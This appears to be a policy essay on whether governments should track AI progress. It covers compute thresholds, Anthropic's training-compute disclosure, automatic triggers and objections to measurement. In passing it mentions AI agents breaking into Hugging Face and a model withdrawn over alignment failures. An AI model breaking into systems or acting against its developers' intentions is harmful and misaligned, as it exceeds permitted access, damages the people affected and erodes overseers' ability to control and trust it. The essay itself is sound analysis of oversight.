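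Before Anthropic's disclosure, a common worry was that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. One alternative is to cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expected that rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

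### What does Anthropic's compute disclosure cover?

The American thresholds seem to have the opposite problem and cover too few models. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure includes post-training. California's law also counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its 10²⁶ threshold, so the figure and the threshold measure roughly the same thing.

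But the disclosure covers only "most" released models. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest released models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure also doesn't cover the company's unreleased models. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can build the very best model below the threshold, though some models below it did advance the frontier when they came out.

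California's law applies to a developer only if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the compute threshold. If Mythos is above it, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish a report on a Claude model below the threshold. A company that never went above the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable its models were. McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

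Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, the EU's level. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He would also like regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. If AI finds better training methods, capabilities could grow faster without larger training runs, and regulators relying on a compute threshold would miss this.

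Epoch AI's analysis points towards raising the threshold over time, while Anthropic wants to lower it, because they are addressing different problems. A regulator who wants to cover only the leading models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower it as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, Anthropic's tenfold reduction would make up for about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would again be too high.

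European law partly solves this problem. The Commission can add a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations to the list based on other evidence, such as its benchmark results and number of users, and it can change the threshold. This makes compute a first filter instead of the only test. The approach requires more judgement and will probably lead to more legal disputes, but it seems better suited to an indicator that is becoming less informative.

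The disclosure has more serious consequences for proposed international agreements that would limit large training runs. With the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations would take about nine and a half months and 10²⁵ about a month. In nine and a half months, a country could complete 10²⁵ operations with only 1,000 chips, which are much easier to hide. backslashN raises the concern that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or already can.

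Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and methods have since become three times as efficient, training an equally good model would still take 10²⁶. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how many operations Fable 5 took. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish says publishing even this much gives competitors some advantage.

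### Should a measurement trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues list five kinds of indicator for governments to watch. Each bears on a question that divides forecasters. For instance, results on unfamiliar reasoning problems help show whether current methods are enough for general intelligence, and the automation of AI research helps show whether progress could suddenly speed up. Later events have already overtaken parts of their assessment from early 2026:

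| Indicator | Status in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Well below expert level on FrontierMath and similar tests | 94% on FrontierMath by September |
| Automation of AI research | People still direct research strategy | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, by the company's estimate |
| Economic usefulness | Some workers are more productive, but with no visible effect on the whole economy | Still no large effect on output or employment |
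| Investment in compute | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Most of the Claude models released during the year used under 10²⁶ operations |
| Security-related abilities | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity |

Even so, Sarma and colleagues warn against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. They note that AI had passed professional exams and reached near-top scores on tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone had dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

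Anthropic's experience with its own threshold supports them. If a law had required a halt once the pace of progress doubled, the company could have challenged it in court by citing the wide range of METR's estimate.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. They give two examples: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should prompt governments to reconsider any plan that assumes advanced AI is far off. Both may be close. At the doubling time Faisal reports, models would progress from week-long tasks, which GPT-6 Astra can finish, to three-week tasks in about six months.

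The two recommendations are compatible, because reassessing a plan is far less disruptive than halting a training run. If an indicator gives a false alarm, officials lose some time on an unnecessary review. Similarly, existing compute thresholds are trip wires, but crossing one leads to testing and reporting, so few people would call a misplaced threshold a disaster. Governments also use automatic triggers in other areas. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefits begin when a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. That works partly because statisticians have measured unemployment for decades and the payments stop when the rate falls.

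Different policies also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models have been shown to do, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for actual job losses before helping workers, but they have to set up the programmes years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

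Barnett is more worried about waiting. He wants governments to know when AI is close to automating AI research, because that automation would weaken two ways of restraining AI. First, fairly few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government could restrict their research and check that they comply. Such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Second, limits on training would no longer be enough, so inspectors would also have to monitor the much smaller clusters that can run a finished model.

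He therefore recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, along with legal protection for whistleblowers. Governments could go further and regularly interview staff at AI companies, or permanently station inspectors there, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's proposed law also includes embedded evaluators, and that Amodei regards its five elements as a minimum.

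But Barnett doesn't think governments should rely on tracking to decide when to act, partly because benchmarks are hard to translate into a level of risk. He recommends inexpensive early steps, such as fitting new AI chips with a way to verify their location and keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories.

Sarma and colleagues also favour early investment in monitoring and expertise, but they give more weight to the harm that acting too soon can do. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, make open models harder to develop and hold back defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent.

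A sensible compromise is to make the less disruptive responses automatic and leave the more disruptive ones to people's judgement. For example, a company that reported a certain level of research automation might have to admit inspectors within a month, but ministers would still decide whether to stop training. However, ministers may decide too slowly to keep up with the technology. A government that accepts this compromise should prepare the more disruptive responses in advance, including the legal powers, so that it can act as soon as ministers decide.

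### Has a measurement changed a public decision?

Clear cases of governments acting on measurements are hard to find. Companies have done so, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra and as IBM did after Gender Shades. Government decisions more often follow incidents, lobbying or a general sense that AI is advancing. The White House Accord, for instance, doesn't depend on any score.

California is perhaps the best example. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked experts for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. That report cited warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI, based on their own tests, that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. SB 53 was revised to follow the report's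 recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025, less than five months after the last of those warnings. But the test results were one part of a broader case for transparency, and the bill might well have passed without them. SB 53 also kept a compute threshold, despite Newsom's earlier objection.

US export controls on AI chips are a more direct example of a government acting on a measurement, though it measured hardware. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips that were almost as fast but exchanged data just slowly enough to be legal. A year later, the government responded by dropping the data limit and adopting new measures of computing performance.

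Compute thresholds for AI models may soon get a similar test. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the state should change its definition of a frontier model. The first recommendation is due four weeks after Anthropic's compute disclosure.

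## Can tracking do harm, or take the place of action?

Governments have rarely acted on measurements of AI, which limits how much good tracking has done so far. Some critics go further and argue that published measurements speed up the race between developers, that the people doing the measuring could do more useful safety work, that good policy doesn't need forecasts, or that false alarms and self-serving figures make people less willing to heed the next warning.

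### Do published scores feed the race?

Public charts of AI progress can speed that progress up, so anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a reason to dislike them. A chart gives companies a score to beat and helps persuade investors that more money will bring better models. It also shows rivals what is possible, and a company is more likely to fund an attempt when it knows the thing can be done.

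*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about METR's time-horizon chart. Its author once made a task for METR's suite and is now less proud of such work. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called progress on long tasks the exponential curve to bet on. They extended METR's seven-month doubling time to predict agents that could reliably do a day's expert work by 2028 and a year's by 2034. The post's author thinks the chart has probably brought AI companies more funding.

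The post compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up. The author believes that time horizons likewise help cause the progress they predict and on balance increase the danger, though the author is unsure of this.

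The dates are evidence against a large effect. A commenter on the post points out that METR first published the chart on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced any model released before then. METR's seven-month trend covers the six years before publication, and Epoch AI dates the later speedup to 2024. Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 did come after the chart, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as its cause, and extra investment would most obviously buy compute. The companies' fast-growing revenue also gave investors more direct evidence than a chart did.

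The commenter also argues that progress follows scaling laws, the statistical relationships between a model's abilities and the resources used to train it, which don't depend on anyone's will. This is less convincing, because scaling laws describe what a developer gets for a given amount of compute, but people still decide how much compute to buy.

Tracking could be worthwhile even if publicity speeds up progress. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away, and tracking lets defenders start work two months sooner. Publicity would have to make progress 20% faster to cancel this gain, because the ability would then arrive in ten months. But if nobody starts work sooner, even a small acceleration makes things worse.

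### Why companies keep figures secret

Companies give a similar reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In his statement, reproduced by Chan and Huamani, McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup could give others a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In OpenAI's post on log-perplexity, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he decided that the industry's need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

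The two companies were protecting different information. A competitor who learns that OpenAI's loss has fallen to 0.76 may try harder, but still doesn't know how OpenAI did it. McCandlish worried about revealing causes, which would help a rival much more. Chinese developers keep up with American ones partly by copying proven methods and, according to ChinaTalk, by picking up ideas even from parties in San Francisco. A score alone would give them little help with either.

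Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that loss figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish its own, and urged Anthropic to do the same. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, 12 days after Pachocki's post, although Mowshowitz had thought that Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December because of legal restrictions that follow a share offering. Microsoft had already released its own figure by then. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led rivals to disclose more, but it is too early to tell whether it also led them to train faster.

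Confidential reporting is a middle course. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for it, possibly using industry-wide aggregates. They suggest starting with four of their 14 metrics, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and how companies divide their compute.

Publishing only an aggregate does little to keep companies' figures confidential when there are few companies. Suppose three companies give 5%, 6% and 13% of their compute to safety research, and a regulator publishes the average, 8%. The first company can work out that the other two figures add up to 19%, but not what each one is. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure. An average can also hide one company that is racing ahead, so officials need the individual figures even if the public sees only the average. Publishing each company's figures after six months would be another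 compromise, but if capabilities double every four months, the public would be one and a half doublings behind.

### Does measuring displace more useful work?

The LessWrong post also asks whose decisions the time horizon has improved. The post acknowledges that safety researchers use this measure to plan their work and to judge what an AI system could do. But its influence has spread much further, to people who use it for very different purposes. The New York Times reported that optimists cited the time-horizon chart as proof that AGI was close, and people worried about safety as evidence of coming catastrophe. An article in The Atlantic used it as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble.

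Many ordinary people now use AI every day, so the author thinks they already have a good idea of what it can do, even if their impressions are about six months out of date. The author therefore thinks precise measurements benefit companies and investors more than the public, which bears much of the risk. Measuring also occupies some of the field's most capable people, and the author would rather they tried to change the course of AI development than measured exactly how reckless it is. Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so this work is taking more effort.

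The post praises most of METR's other work and does not call for METR to stop all its measuring. It favours tests whose results imply what a developer should do. For example, a bad result on a test of how easily people can monitor a model implies that the developer should make the model easier to monitor. A longer time horizon does not imply any such action, and a company can advertise it.

The author's best reply is that governments seem to learn from such charts. The commenter adds that the time horizon gave *AI 2027* a trend to extrapolate. METR also used the time-horizon trend in its safety assessment of GPT-5.1. It extended the trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose a low risk from the threats it had considered.

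There is also evidence that independent measurements change minds when companies' own statements don't. In Mowshowitz's account, METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. He was surprised that they found it surprising, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same for some time.

But as in the earlier value-of-information example, changing someone's mind has little value unless it changes what they choose to do. Tests of specific dangers have led to the clearest changes. OpenAI restricted work on Astra after it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI later had to withdraw a model that would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. Broad measures such as the time horizon have no comparable record of changing decisions.

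So the post is probably right that an extra researcher would do more good designing tests tied to decisions than measuring the time horizon slightly more precisely. That doesn't mean the field could do without general measures. A monitoring system that works for today's model may fail for one twice as capable, and the people building the next monitoring system need some idea of how long they have.

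### Are forecasts needed at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for setting policy without relying on forecasts of when AI will become dangerous. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says many bottlenecks separate a rise on a capability chart from its effects on the economy.

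Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from many past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, since a restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from many kinds of shocks. Several of their proposals are "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops.

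In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they applied this to hacking and biological weapons. They argue that restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because open models soon catch up, and that enforcing stricter limits could require permanent government control over what people may build and publish. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download them, but they became a core part of defence because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems.

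*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial agreement between the two camps on near-term policy, despite fundamental disagreements about AI's long-term course. This is good evidence that many sensible measures don't depend on a date for AGI.

The objection is weaker as a case against tracking, because Narayanan and Kapoor want much of it themselves. Their no-regret measures include early warning systems and incident reports. Their *At a glance* lists a project they introduced in April 2026 to test AI on long, messy tasks. It also lists an essay from August arguing that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

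One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also supports measurement. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It would either hit or miss, and more observations settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor say that catastrophic misalignment is similar, because further research could show whether the risk is real. If they are right, policymakers have a strong reason to fund that research.

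Their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover deliberate misuse either because, as they acknowledge, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They also concede that the early internet briefly gave attackers an advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. So it matters when attackers gain an ability, even if AI takes decades to change the economy.

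How much it matters depends on the measure:

| Measure | Main cost | How much does timing matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Low, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI | Hardly at all |
| Protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports | Low | Hardly at all |
| Repairing software in hospitals, schools and power grids | Substantial, but the repairs are useful anyway | Mainly for deciding what to repair first |
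| Encouraging companies to release open-weight models | Nobody can recall the weights if a model proves dangerous | A lot |
| Holding a model back so that defenders can prepare | Lost revenue and delayed benefits | A lot, because rivals may catch up within months |
| Halting frontier training | Very high | A lot |

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the problem in the fourth row. They favour open models for now, but say that releasing them widely could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also say governments should be readier to change course if AI's trajectory changes. A government can do that only if it notices the change.

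Other advocates of flexible policy also rely on forecasts. *Radical Optionality*, a policy essay, warns that governments are tempted to put off action when they are uncertain, and that delay has its own risks. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, says the case for keeping options open assumes, among other things, a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. That is a rough forecast, and judging it requires some knowledge of current progress.

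Resilience also can't replace a warning until it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and blame a policymaking process with too many veto points and too much procedure. Better tracking can't fix that process, but it can show which missing defences are most urgent.

### What happens after a false alarm?

AI companies have been describing their own products as dangerous since 2019, according to Tech Trenches. In February of that year, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the full version in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. After enough warnings like this, people may ignore one that turns out to be right. Tornado warnings offer some evidence of this. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes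 killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false.

Even a good test can give many false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a dangerous ability has a 5% chance of appearing in a given quarter. A test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. The test will give a correct warning in 4.5% of quarters and a false one in 9.5%, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false. Officials who expect every warning to be correct will soon stop trusting the test. If they know its error rate, they can respond to a first warning with a modest step, such as a second test.

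Disappointing releases can mislead people too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several publications suggested that AI progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes how this idea spread in Washington. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. Obsolete notes that Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, but the GPT-5 launch is unlikely to have been the main reason, because Nvidia had already said in July that the government would grant the licences.

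In this case the indicators were more reliable than the public mood. GPT-5's time horizon was about 27 times GPT-4's, and it solved 65% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2.8% for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023. A New Scientist article that reported a slowdown had relied partly on MMLU, a benchmark on which GPT-4 had left little room for improvement. Many people also compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only a few months old. Closer attention to longer trends would have corrected the impression of a slowdown.

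Officials later stopped dismissing the warnings. In September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump signed the White House Accord with AI executives. Around the same time, Mowshowitz wrote that public opinion was continuing to shift towards AI safety. These events suggest that warnings can regain credibility, but they came after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an early warning is of limited use if officials believe it only after an incident.

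Company warnings are also hard to score. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, a statement that no later event could have proved wrong. The warning was reasonable as a precaution, but it does little to build a track record. A forecaster who gives a date and a probability can earn trust over time, even if some predictions fail.

### Who chooses the indicators?

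Companies have reasons to publish the figures that suit them. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power, while a modest estimate of progress can help a company avoid stricter rules. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning when its training delay made headlines, though some of the buying came from funds that had to add the stock that day. On the other hand, Amodei has said that by holding back Mythos from February to June, the company probably lost much of a lead of several months, which, if true, makes advertising a less likely motive for holding it back.

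Anthropic's August risk report is better evidence of a problem, because the public version made the speedup look further from twofold than the private one did. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the wording. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR's assessment relied on Anthropic's own capability index instead of the better-known public one. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve might be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits its sample of test data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but outsiders can't easily check.

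A company's figures can be accurate even when it has an interest in what they show, and some published figures are unflattering. Anthropic reported how small a share of its research compute went to safety, which a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to do. A company's own figures are also often the only ones available on AI's role in its research. The best remedy for possible bias is for outsiders to choose the indicators before seeing the results, and for companies to keep reporting them even when the results become embarrassing.

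Secrecy makes this problem worse. A company that publishes less gives its rivals less help, but the public then has to rely more on the company's own account. An independent reviewer with confidential access can reduce both problems if the reviewer is free to contradict the company in public, as METR did over the August report.

### What would defeat the case for tracking?

| Objection | What it would have to show | What it shows |
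|---|---|---|
| Measurement feeds the race | Tracking brings danger forward by more time than its warnings gain, even if companies report confidentially | Investors cite METR's chart, but the long trend and the 2024 speedup came before it. Details of methods are probably riskier to publish than scores |
| Measurement displaces action | Most people who measure AI would reduce risk more by doing something else | Tests of specific dangers have changed companies' decisions, while general capability charts have no comparable record |
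| Forecasts are unnecessary | Every worthwhile measure is cheap, reversible and useful in any likely future | Many are, and people with different forecasts support them. Open releases, delays and halts to training still depend on timing |
| False alarms and self-interest destroy trust | People would make better decisions if they ignored the indicators | False alarms probably do reduce trust, though there is little direct evidence for AI. At least one company report understated progress, and an outside reviewer with private access caught it |
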